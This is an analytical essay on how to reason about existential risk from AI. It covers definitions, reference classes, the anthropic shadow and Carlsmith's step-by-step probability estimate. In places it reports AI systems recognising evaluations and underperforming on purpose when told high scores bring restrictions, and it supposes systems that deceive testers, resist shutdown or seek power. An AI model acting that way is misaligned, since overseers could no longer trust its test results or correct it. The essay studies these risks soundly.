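# Why existential risk from AI is hard to reason about, and how to reason about it

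## What is being asked, and why it is said to be unusually hard

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, including permanent loss of control over its own future. Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI causes such a catastrophe. The worry is as old as computing but has recently entered general politics. Associated Press' *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) reported that disputes over whether the scenarios were plausible had heated up by September 2026, after several executives had endorsed slowing the technology. That same month, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Paul Christiano, who studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near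 term". Other experts consider such outcomes implausible.

Many people in the debate state a probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, known informally as their P(doom). Two such numbers are comparable only if both people mean the same outcome and time limit, and often they don't.

### What counts, and how it might happen

The usual definition of existential risk goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who sorted risks in *Existential Risks* (2002) by how many people they affect and how badly. He kept the word "existential" for those that affect all of humankind and would either wipe out intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war with conventional weapons falls outside this definition because humanity could recover. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) also classes the Black Death, which killed a third of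 Europe, and the influenza of 1918, which killed 50 to 100 million people, as catastrophic but not existential. The essay *Endgame Philosophy* objects that Bostrom set the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high" and so demoted most of the mass violence in history.

According to AEI's *global existential risks*, the American law that ordered a federal assessment of these risks defines them more narrowly, as extinction alone. Someone who expects AI to leave humanity alive but powerless should therefore give a high estimate of the risk under Bostrom's definition and a low one under the American law. Bostrom's later paper *Existential Risk* refers to the loss of potential for "desirable future development", so people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about the risk because they disagree about what is desirable.

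Most of the literature is about three routes from AI to such an outcome. Each route includes many threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how a particular harm would happen.

In the first, people lose control to misaligned systems, which pursue aims their developers and users did not intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that grew out of a summit of governments, names three conditions for this: the systems are capable enough to undermine human control, they tend to use their capabilities that way, and they are deployed in a way that gives them the opportunity. California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice already mention loss of control, but *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common definition of it in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries.

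Deliberate misuse, such as using AI to build a pathogen or cripple infrastructure, requires no defect in the system. Grey and Segerie worry that AI could let a single motivated person do what used to take a team of experts.

The third route is a gradual loss of human influence, without a revolt or an attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well because they depend on human work and participation. As AI replaces that work, a government funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to represent its citizens, and firms that keep humans in charge lose to firms that don't. People might end up unable to influence anything that matters, or in the extreme case unable to feed themselves.

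### Known odds, deep uncertainty, and the unlisted

A roulette player does not know where the ball will land but knows the odds exactly. Probability theory is at its most comfortable here.

Deep uncertainty is a situation in which informed people cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. For example, a couple deciding whether to buy a house in a town with one large employer can list what might happen over thirty years, such as the firm growing, the firm leaving or a railway arriving. But they can't agree on the odds or how to work them out, and perhaps not on how bad it would be to be stuck there.

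There are also outcomes nobody has thought to list. In 2018, a restaurant owner listing dangers to the business would have included fire, theft and a rent increase, but probably not a government order closing every restaurant for months.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that AI belongs partly in this last class, and they use insurance mathematics to show why that hurts. In a simple insurer's model the total loss up to time $t$ is

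$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

where $N(t)$ is the number of harmful events so far and $Z_i$ is the loss from each. For a new drug, both quantities are within reach. Doctors already know what liver damage looks like and what it costs, so the open question is how often the drug causes it. For AI, nobody can write down the distribution of $Z$ without first having some idea of what could go wrong. Imagination can shrink the gap a little. The US terrorism insurance programme, for example, makes insurers estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, which has never happened. But an estimate for a listed event puts no bound on the unlisted ones.

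### Five reasons for the difficulty

Bengio and colleagues trace the concern about losing control of machines to the computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom roughly ranked the sudden ways intelligent life could end. He put "badly programmed superintelligence" (a superintelligence is an intellect far beyond the human) fourth, just below the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody switches it off. His example was a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem, turns the solar system into a calculator and kills the person who asked. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the newer gradual scenarios, follows the later development of sudden-takeover stories through Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008, Bostrom again in 2014, Toby Ord in 2020 and Joe Carlsmith in 2022.

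Over those years, five reasons why the subject is hard to reason about have become standard: an existential catastrophe has no precedent, failure allows no second attempt, the arguments concern systems that do not exist yet, AI systems may react to being studied, and the companies and states involved react to one another.

Because there is no precedent, forecasters can't start, as they usually do, from how often this sort of thing happens. (Whether other past cases can be used instead is disputed.) As a result, expert estimates vary widely. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which presents an interactive probability model, notes that two meteorologists rarely put the chance of rain at 15% and 80%, whereas gaps that large are common among experts on AI risk.

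An existential catastrophe allows no second attempt, and Bostrom's 2002 statement of this problem is still the standard one. People learned to manage fires, epidemics, car crashes and reactor accidents by going through them. For an existential risk, he wrote, the approach of "see what happens, limit damages, and learn from experience" is unworkable, so society has to anticipate new threats and pay for prevention beforehand. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* makes the same point about AI, arguing that nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe, and then adjust the system. This is true only of the final failure. People can survive smaller failures and learn from them, so a lot depends on whether those come first.

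Researchers can experiment freely on existing AI systems, but the question about extinction mostly concerns later, more capable ones. Experiments on today's systems bear on those only if there is a further argument that the two are alike. The essay *all technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* takes the strongest position, arguing that AI safety works as normal science for current systems, but that for superintelligence no measurement can settle whether anyone is making progress, and the community's opinions decide what counts as good work. This is somewhat overstated, because an argument about a future system can still have premises that are checkable now, even though its conclusion can't be checked in advance.

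People sometimes behave differently when they are being studied, and an AI system might too. *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky, gives the examples of the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean while running a sophisticated doping operation, and King Lear, who learned too late that how people treat a man with power is a poor guide to how they will treat him once he has given it away. There is already some evidence of such behaviour in AI. Bengio and colleagues describe evaluation awareness, an AI system's recognition that it is being tested, as increasingly common. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.

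Finally, strategic dynamics make the risk harder to reason about, because the best choice for each company or state depends on what the others do and are expected to do. A developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one. Predictions also affect these choices. A forecast that a rival is close to a breakthrough is a reason to hurry, while a frightening enough forecast may prompt a slowdown that makes the forecast false. Foresight doesn't solve the problem either. Bostrom noted that people predicted the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union and that it happened anyway.

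### Comparison with other global risks

RAND (2024), an American research institute, assessed AI for the US Department of Homeland Security alongside asteroids, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. In the summary of its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, RAND promises estimates of likelihood only "where feasible". Comparing such risks is contentious, and *Democratising Risk* criticises the field for having no settled way to compare risks that come with different amounts of evidence. The table below only shows which of the five reasons apply to each risk. The marks are judgements, and RAND did not make them.

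| Risk | No precedent | No second attempt | System does not exist yet | Subject reacts to study | Actors react to one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Yes: no society has lost control to machines | Yes, for the final failure | Yes: the worst scenarios need more capable systems | Yes: models sometimes recognise tests | Yes: companies and states compete for the lead |
| Asteroid impact | Partly: smaller impacts and craters supply a rate | Yes, for a large enough body | No: the rocks are already in orbit | No: tracking a rock does not change its path | Barely: nobody gains from an impact, though states may leave the cost of defence to others |
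| Nuclear war | Partly: two bombings in 1945, never an all-out exchange | Yes, if civilisation does not recover | No: the arsenals exist, though their effect on climate is uncertain | Partly: governments hide forces from inspectors | Yes: deterrence consists of this |
| Engineered pandemic | Partly: natural plagues are a guide to spread, less so to design | Yes, for the worst case; lesser outbreaks teach | Partly: the pathogen may be new, but its biology is familiar | Partly: the virus does not hide, its makers do | Partly: one state's secret programme can provoke another's |
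| Climate change | Partly: past climates and present warming supply data | Partly: slow warming allows correction, some changes are irreversible | No: scientists can measure the climate now | No: the atmosphere ignores thermometers | Yes: each state gains from cuts that others make |

Nobody has seen an asteroid impact end a civilisation, but the risk is easier to estimate than the risk from AI because large and small rocks obey the same physics, so astronomers can extrapolate from smaller impacts. Bostrom gives an estimate that a body a kilometre or more across hits the Earth about once every half a million years. The risk of an engineered pandemic is more like the risk from AI. Bostrom's example is a group of Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice and accidentally created a mousepox strain with 100% mortality.

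### Degree or kind?

AI is the only row with a plain "yes" in every column, but a sceptic can reasonably reply that each of the five difficulties also occurs elsewhere, and people work despite it. Governments launch programmes without precedent. The crew of the first Moon landing had no second attempt. Engineers argue about bridges before anyone has built them, tax inspectors study people who rearrange their affairs in response, and generals and traders predict opponents who are predicting them. According to *AI Safety Isn't So Unique*, even in safety research only the last step, determining whether anyone can build a superintelligence safely, is much harder to check than in other fields. The sceptic concludes that AI differs in degree, and that wider error bars are enough to account for this without a new way of thinking.

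Having several difficulties at once does not by itself make AI unusually hard to reason about either, because the first atomic test in 1945 had several too. Some of the bomb's builders worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They had no precedent, the bomb did not exist until that morning, and there would be no second attempt if it went wrong. The physicists still calculated, correctly, that the atmosphere would not ignite.

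Some also see the difficulty as a reason to doubt the estimates. The researcher Ben Garfinkel, writing on a forum as bgarfinkel, observes that people who study existential risks tend to worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. Someone first hearing of a strange danger might reasonably give it something like a 10% chance of ending badly. Analysis can lower that figure for a well-understood danger, but a murky one may stay at 10% only because nobody knows how to examine it. According to Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, while concrete technical dangers need rigorous evaluation.

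Garfinkel's point seems right as a warning about where numbers come from. It doesn't show that the murky risks are small, since a risk can be hard to analyse and still be real.

The better reply to the sceptic is that each difficulty has a usual remedy, which tends to work only when the other difficulties are absent. Drug companies give a new compound to a few volunteers first, which works because there is time to stop if someone reacts badly. Bridge builders can't risk a collapse, so they test the parts beforehand, which works because a steel beam behaves the same way in the laboratory as it does over a river. Sports officials can't trust every clean drug test, but they can expose a cheat years later, because cycling survives a fraudulent champion. In 1945, physicists considering whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere had a theory of nuclear reactions to calculate with, and the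 atmosphere could not mislead them. AI developers have no comparable theory, and Bengio and colleagues point out that developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model. Managing other people comes closest to combining all the difficulties, and as Boaz Barak remarks in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), people have had thousands of years of practice and still haven't worked out how to get along.

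The combination matters, then, only if the remedies fail together. Small accidents must either not come first or not resemble the fatal one, good behaviour in tests must be weak evidence of good behaviour with real power, and competition must leave too little time to find out how a system would behave. If any of these conditions is false, some ordinary methods become usable again. Survivable accidents that resembled the worst case would allow a good deal of trial and error, and tests that predicted behaviour in deployment would make the lack of precedent much less troubling.

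The case for special difficulty is strongest for sudden loss of control to a misaligned system, where all three conditions could hold at once. In misuse, it is people who do the hiding, and police and intelligence services have long experience of watching people. Gradual disempowerment would leave years to notice it, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that noticing would be enough, because the companies that gain from replacing human workers would also gain the money and influence to shape the public's response.

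## Finding comparisons when nothing like it has happened

Forecasters usually begin with a base rate, which is how often an event occurred in a reference class, the set of past cases they treat as similar enough to the present one. A car insurer, for example, looks up how often drivers in the same city had accidents, then adjusts for age and type of car. People who skip this step can make large errors. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal imagines asking a friend how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a caldera-forming eruption in the next fifty years. The friend knows nothing about volcanoes, feels it would be arrogant to be 99% sure it won't happen, and says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

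We have no record of AI catastrophes that could correct a guess in this way. Astronomers have the same problem with large asteroid impacts, so they extrapolate from smaller ones.

### How astronomers do it

US satellites detected about 300 fireballs between February 1994 and September 2002, according to Science News' *Bursting in Air*. The brightness and duration of each flash indicate how much energy $E$ the object released. If astronomers assume a density $\rho$ and a speed $v$, they can convert the energy into a diameter:

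$$D = \left(\frac{12E}{\pi \rho v^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

Small objects arrive far more often than large ones, and the relation is roughly a power law:

$$R(>D) = R_0\left(\frac{D}{D_0}\right)^{-b}$$

Here $R(>D)$ is the yearly number of impacts by objects wider than $D$, $R_0$ is the observed number for a reference width $D_0$, and $b$ measures how quickly impacts get rarer with size. *The flux of small near-Earth objects colliding with the Earth* (Brown et al., 2002) found that objects 1 to 10 metres across follow the same law as those wider than 50 metres. That is a good reason to trust the law for objects between 10 and 50 metres across, and some reason to extend it further.

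*Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. II* (Cheng and Scolnic, 2026) puts a dozen impact records on a common scale. One record gives a $b$ of 2.7 and about 0.22 impacts a year by objects wider than 10 metres, or one every four and a half years. An asteroid a kilometre across is a hundred times wider, so impacts of that size should be $100^{2.7}$, or about 250,000, times rarer. That is one every 1.1 million years, which is within a factor of about two of Bostrom's figure of half a million. Astronomers can also check the rate by using telescopes to count the large asteroids that pass near the Earth.

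The last step is to estimate the damage an impact of a given size would do. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) explain in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that data from nuclear weapons tests, plus a few physical assumptions, let researchers calculate how large an impact would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide.

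Even this estimate, the standard example of a base rate for an unseen catastrophe, can easily be off by a factor of ten. For objects wider than 10 metres, Cheng and Scolnic found that rates inferred from observations on Earth were 2 to 21 times those that models predict, and that records from the Moon differed from one another by a factor of a hundred. *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) fitted a power law to 748 fireballs. The fit was good over about three orders of magnitude, but the exponent was very uncertain.

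### Extrapolating from small harms to extinction

titotal tried the same thing with terrorism. Researchers had compiled more than 13,000 attacks over fifty years and found that the number of deaths per attack follows a power law. titotal extended that power law to an attack that kills everyone and got a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from terrorism in the next fifty years.

titotal recommends not taking this number very seriously, and gives good reasons. The data cover about three orders of magnitude in deaths, and the extrapolation needs another seven. If the line actually bends slightly downwards, the answer could be a thousand times too high. The slope also moved between 1.5 and 3 during the period, and over seven orders of magnitude a change of one in the slope changes the answer by a factor of ten million.

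With AI, the exercise fails earlier, because too few people have died from AI to fit a line. A line fitted anyway would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but it would describe current systems, and the worry is about later ones. A kilometre-wide asteroid is just a bigger version of a ten-metre one, but nobody knows whether a chatbot that gives someone fatal medical advice is a small version of a system that escapes human control. The two may have very little in common. AI also has no agreed measure of size comparable to energy for asteroids, and no equivalent of the nuclear test data to show how capable a system must be before it could overpower everyone.

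A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also points out that AI risk has no clean "no precautions" rate to start from. Astronomers can work out how often asteroids would hit if nobody did anything about them, and then consider deflection separately. But without human activity, there would be no AI. And because a product that ignores its users is a bad product, it is hard to imagine companies improving their systems without making them more controllable.

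### Four candidate classes

AI's own history is too short to judge the risk from, so people look for comparisons elsewhere. The most reassuring comparison is with earlier new technologies, since there have been thousands and none has destroyed humanity. An important reason is that people build technologies for their own benefit, discover the faults in use and fix them, which is also true of AI. But a misaligned AI system might try to stop engineers from shutting it down, which a faulty boiler doesn't do. The count of thousands is also misleading, because most inventions never could have killed everyone, so their record isn't evidence that AI is safe. If you keep only technologies that plausibly could, such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, you have a handful of cases and some decades of experience.

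Past economic transformations, mainly farming and industrialisation, suggest that AI would cause enormous disruption but that humanity would survive it. They changed nearly every kind of work and destroyed whole occupations, as AI might. But factories still needed people to run them, and states still needed workers, soldiers and taxpayers. Working horses were no longer needed once engines could do their work, and their numbers fell sharply. Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, starts when people are no longer needed either.

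Industrial accidents that kill many people, such as the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, suggest that disasters recur and that a few are far worse than the rest. The comparison with AI is fairly convincing on causes, since both involve complicated systems, operators who only partly understand them, and pressure to keep going despite warnings. However, the amount of gas in the tank limits the damage from a leak. An AI system that could copy itself or acquire resources would have no such limit, so the largest industrial accident on record is of little use for estimating how bad an AI disaster could be.

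The most alarming comparison is with more capable species displacing less capable ones. Humans have driven many species to extinction, often as a side effect of farming or building rather than out of hostility. An AI system much more capable than people could likewise use resources that people need. But people design AI systems, choose what to train them on and can test them before release, and no animal had that kind of influence over humans. It is also unclear how to count species such as rats, which do very well around people, and cattle, which are numerous because people find them useful.

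The record of species can even support a different worry, that general intelligence may not help a species last. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) raises this worry by comparing the long survival of other species with the short history of *Homo sapiens*. The paper acknowledges that this comparison suffers from survivorship bias, because it uses only species that exist today.

### How much the choice matters

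Suppose an analyst compares AI with other new technologies and finds that none has caused an existential catastrophe. The observed rate is zero, but that doesn't show that such a catastrophe is impossible, just as ten tails in a row don't show that a coin can't land heads.

Laplace's rule of succession is the classic way of handling this. Before looking at the record, treat every possible value $p$ of the unknown chance as equally plausible. Then weight each value by $(1-p)^n$, the probability that $n$ cases would pass without the event. The average is the estimate for the next case:

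$$\frac{\int_0^1 p(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp} = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

If the analyst counts ten transformative technologies, the rule gives 1/12, or about 8%, for the next one. If she counts a thousand inventions, it gives 1/1,002, or about 0.1%. The two answers differ by a factor of more than 80 only because she divided the same history differently.

Counting time instead of inventions doesn't help. Counting the eight decades since 1945 without human extinction gives a 10% chance of it in the next decade. Counting the roughly 2,000 centuries that *Homo sapiens* has survived gives 0.05% for the next century. These estimates can't both be right, because the risk over a century must be at least as high as the risk over its first decade.

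The rule assumes that every case has the same chance of ending in catastrophe and that, if you knew this chance, learning the outcome of one case wouldn't help you predict another. Neither assumption is true of technologies, which become more powerful and build on one another. The assumption that all values of $p$ start out equally plausible is also questionable, because it implies a 50% chance that the first technology would destroy humanity. Another standard starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on chances near 0 and 1 and would give about 4.5% and 0.05% instead of 8% and 0.1%. So Laplace's rule is useful for showing how much the result depends on the analyst's choices, but neither 8% nor 0.1% is an estimate of the risk from AI.

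### Can any class justify a number?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that no reference class can justify a probability of extinction from AI. They accept that this is a matter of degree, because no event has a single correct class. For car accidents, they suggest, the choice of data might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Finding a suitable class is harder for political events, and harder still for extinction from AI. They reject animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as classes, because none of these is evidence about whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Past disasters may still offer qualitative lessons. But a government that restricts what people may do should explain why, and it can't do that with a number from an arbitrary class.

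The best-known reply comes from Philip Tetlock, who has studied forecasting for decades and whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote. He points out that a Greek exit from the eurozone in 2015, though it would have been the first by any country, belonged to several broader classes: failed negotiations, countries withdrawing from international agreements, and forced currency conversions. A forecaster can look up how often such events happen, choose a starting estimate based on those rates, and adjust it. Tetlock defends the same approach for the collapse of the Soviet Union and the Arab Spring.

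Tetlock is right that uniqueness alone doesn't prevent estimation, since any event is unique if you describe it in enough detail. But his classes for Greece all involve governments making decisions under pressure, so they share similar causes. The classes for AI have much less in common. Suppose a forecaster takes 0.1% from the history of inventions and 50% from a guess about species. The ordinary average is 25% and the geometric average is about 2%, and both depend heavily on whether she includes the species comparison.

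Tetlock's method works better on parts of the problem. We have records of how often companies release products they know to be faulty, and of how long regulators take to respond to a new danger. Getting from these records to a probability of catastrophe requires a step-by-step argument, which has its own problems.

Narayanan and Kapoor also put the burden of proof on people who want restrictive policies, but that is a view about politics and doesn't change the probability of existential catastrophe.

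### Looking back from a world that survived

If humans had died out, nobody would be here to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes natural catastrophes look rarer than they are, and that survival so far is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

In their simplest model, $P$ is the chance of a huge volcanic eruption in some period, and $Q$ is the chance that humanity survives one. Among the histories that still contain people to look back, the proportion with an eruption is

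$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}$$

If $P$ is 1/2 and $Q$ is 1/10, this is 1/11, so the true chance is 5.5 times what survivors would expect to find in their past. The gap grows as the event gets deadlier. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates based on history.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that they leave out half of the evidence. Long survival is itself a sign that deadly events are rare, and this exactly cancels the bias. If there were $k$ eruptions in $n$ periods and humanity survived them all, the probability of that particular history is

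$$P^k(1-P)^{n-k}Q^k$$

The survival factor, $Q^k$, doesn't contain $P$, so once you know how many eruptions there were, surviving them gives you no further information about how often they happen.

Suppose two planets both have $Q$ at 1/10. The chance of an eruption in each period is 1/2 on the violent planet and 1/11 on the calm one. After ten periods, the violent planet has about a 0.25% chance of still being inhabited, and the calm one about 43%. A survivor who initially thought the two equally likely should now favour the calm planet by about 170 to 1. Then she finds traces of exactly one eruption. Among survivors, that record is about four times as common on the violent planet, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues describe. Her odds fall to about 40 to 1 in favour of the calm planet. She would have got the same answer by ignoring survival and comparing how likely each planet is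 to have exactly one eruption in ten periods, because the survival probabilities cancel.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's geology and would have existed whatever happened here. She can clearly treat the geological record as ordinary evidence. A human with the same information differs only in knowing that he is the human, and it is hard to see why that should change what he concludes about volcanoes.

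Thomas acknowledges that this relies on a disputed assumption about how to reason when an event affects the number of observers. But the result doesn't seem to depend on his theory alone. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* uses the self-sampling assumption, on which you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers. It starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that the Cold War had a 99% chance of ending in nuclear extinction and that it had a 10% chance. After survival, the probability of the more dangerous hypothesis falls to 1.1%. The foundations are still debated, and *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) proposes another framework. Still, Thomas's objection looks strong enough that nobody should multiply a historical risk by 5.5 based on the original model.

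The dispute matters less for AI than it might seem. Ćirković and colleagues mostly discuss natural hazards, and they say that deep history is generally a poor source of information about man-made ones. Our survival so far is weak evidence about superintelligent AI simply because nobody has built it yet.

### Using comparisons anyway

An analyst can still use these comparisons. She should choose several reference classes before working out what probability each implies, because otherwise it is too easy to keep only those that support her existing view. For each class, she should write down which causes it shares with AI and which it lacks, and then report the full range of estimates. If the history of technology alone gives anything from 0.1% to 8% depending on how she counts, reporting an average of 4% would hide that range, which is her most important finding.

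The analyst should also separate analogies that supply a frequency from those that only suggest a mechanism. Fireballs supply a frequency, while the displacement of species suggests a mechanism in which a more capable party ruins a weaker one without wishing it harm. Whether this applies to AI depends on whether AI systems would compete with people for things people need, and whether people could stop them, not on how many species have gone extinct. Industrial accidents suggest a mechanism that is easier to check now, because investigators can find out whether AI companies ignore warnings when they are in a hurry. Neither the displacement of species nor industrial accidents can supply a percentage for AI risk, so any percentage quoted with them must come from another source.

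## Turning an argument into a probability

When past cases don't provide a rate, people usually break the route to catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each step, and multiply the probabilities. Carlsmith (2021) did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* for one route, in which people lose control of misaligned systems that seek power. Several later attempts to calculate the risk use his steps.

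### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems he calls APS, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Such a system outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans, and it models the world accurately enough to predict what it could achieve by gaining power over people. Carlsmith asks whether systems like this will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, a date he chose because he and many of his readers could expect to live until then.

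Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
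| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first figure is a forecast of AI progress, and Carlsmith invites readers to replace it with their own. He left a 20% chance that the second premise is false because tasks that seem to need planning might not, and collections of narrow tools could then do most of the work.

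He found the third premise much harder to think about. He expects a system that would never seek power under any circumstances to be very difficult to build. But developers only need one that behaves well in the situations it meets, and training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot with that. He also expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems unless the system is deceiving its testers. However, a dangerous system may be so profitable that a company convinces itself to deploy it, or deploys it despite knowing the danger because a rival will.

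Carlsmith thinks serious failures are fairly likely if the third premise is true, because tempting but dangerous systems would then be available. His main reason for doubting the fourth premise is that he expects smaller failures to come first and prompt a response. He gives the fifth premise 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, is still a long way from disempowering everyone. He gives the sixth 95%, though he says he hasn't thought much about it. The other 5% allows for the systems that took over creating a good future anyway.

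Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit the premises exactly. In a note of May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without saying which premises had changed. Treating the first two premises as certain and leaving the others unchanged comes close to that, at 9.9%. An estimate like this therefore goes out of date as AI improves, even if nobody learns more about how dangerous the systems are.

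The estimate is also very sensitive to its inputs. When Carlsmith put in low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. Most people would struggle to say whether a step like the third premise was 80% or 90% likely, but six steps at 80% each give 26%, while six at 90% give 53%.

### Does splitting an argument change the answer?

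One objection to this method is that anyone can make a claim look improbable by splitting it into enough stages, which Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple stage fallacy. Suppose a commuter wants to know how likely he is to get to work tomorrow. He lists ten things that have to go right, from waking up to finding the office unlocked, and gives each a 95% chance because anything higher feels overconfident. The product is about 60%, which implies that he should miss two days of work a week, but he hasn't missed one all year.

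People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. Carlsmith's fifth premise is about a world in which companies have already deployed power-seeking systems, early failures haven't stopped them, and the damage has passed a trillion dollars. A reader who pictures today's world with one extra accident will probably choose too low a number.

Finally, a catastrophe can happen even if some of the six premises are false. For example, someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity even if the incentives were weak. Carlsmith accepts this and treats his product as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. Other kinds of AI catastrophe add to the total risk. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* tries to cover every kind of catastrophe from human-level AI in one spreadsheet. It arrives at about 12%, and only half of that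 comes from loss of control.

Carlsmith replies that using fewer steps is also risky, because one broad premise can hide several things that all have to happen. He tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He acknowledges that this is a weak check, since he was used to thinking in six premises and had tried to keep his numbers consistent.

The opposite complaint is that a vivid story makes its ending seem more likely than it is. "The treasurer will resign this year" may sound doubtful, while "the treasurer will resign this year after the auditors find money missing" sounds quite plausible, even though the longer prediction can't be more probable, since it comes true only if she resigns. Accounts of AI takeover contain many details of this kind. Carlsmith has a similar doubt about his own argument, which feels to him like "a very specific way things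 could go". He suspects that such visions of the future are generally wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them considered. He also points out that the friends and colleagues he talks to most about the subject are heavily selected for being worried about it.

Both complaints can be right about the same estimate, since a story may raise a person's initial figure and splitting the story into steps may then lower it. A survey that Bates ran for *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* provides a little evidence about the second effect. In it, 42 people interested in AI risk estimated the probability of each step in a version of Carlsmith's argument, and also directly estimated the overall risk if human-level AI is invented. Multiplying the average answers for the steps gave 18.7%, while the average direct estimate was 23.2%. Among the 14 people who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the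 figures were 29.6% and 39.1%.

Estimating step by step did give a lower answer, by about a fifth to a quarter. That difference is small compared with how much people disagree about AI risk, but it may understate the effect, because respondents answered both kinds of question in the same survey and could have tried to make their answers agree. It still seems worth making both estimates and, if they differ a lot, looking for the step responsible.

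### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, approach the problem from the other end and ask how humanity might survive. They are thinking about the next few thousand years, and they count near-extinction and the loss of meaningful human choice as failures to survive. They describe four layers of safety, any one of which would be enough:

- **Technical plateau:** the science is too hard, so nobody ever builds extremely powerful AI.
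- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals don't lead them to destroy us. They needn't care about people, and systems interested only in obscure mathematics might do.
- **Oversight:** some systems do have dangerous goals, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

Cappelen and colleagues think each layer has a serious weakness. AI keeps improving, and a great deal of money and talent is going into it. A ban would have to hold everywhere, but each developer would gain by breaking it. Powerful systems would compete with people for resources and might resist human control. Oversight would have to work almost perfectly for a very long time, since even a 0.1% yearly risk of failure means a 63% chance of at least one failure over a thousand years.

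To calculate the risk, they estimate the chance that each layer works if all the previous ones have failed. The table gives their examples.

| Point of view | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
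| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

They consider the strong optimist's numbers unreasonable given the weaknesses of each layer, and conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5%. They also point out that an optimist who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of saving us must still give alignment and oversight together at least a 75% chance of working for the risk to be 5% or less.

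This exercise is useful for someone who dismisses stories of catastrophe as speculative, because it shows that stories of survival are speculative too. But the result depends on the number of layers. A person who has no idea and answers 50% every time gets 6.25% with four layers, and 3.1% with a fifth layer for ways of surviving that nobody has listed, which Cappelen and colleagues mention but leave out. With Carlsmith's six premises, the same person gets 1.6% without knowing anything more about AI.

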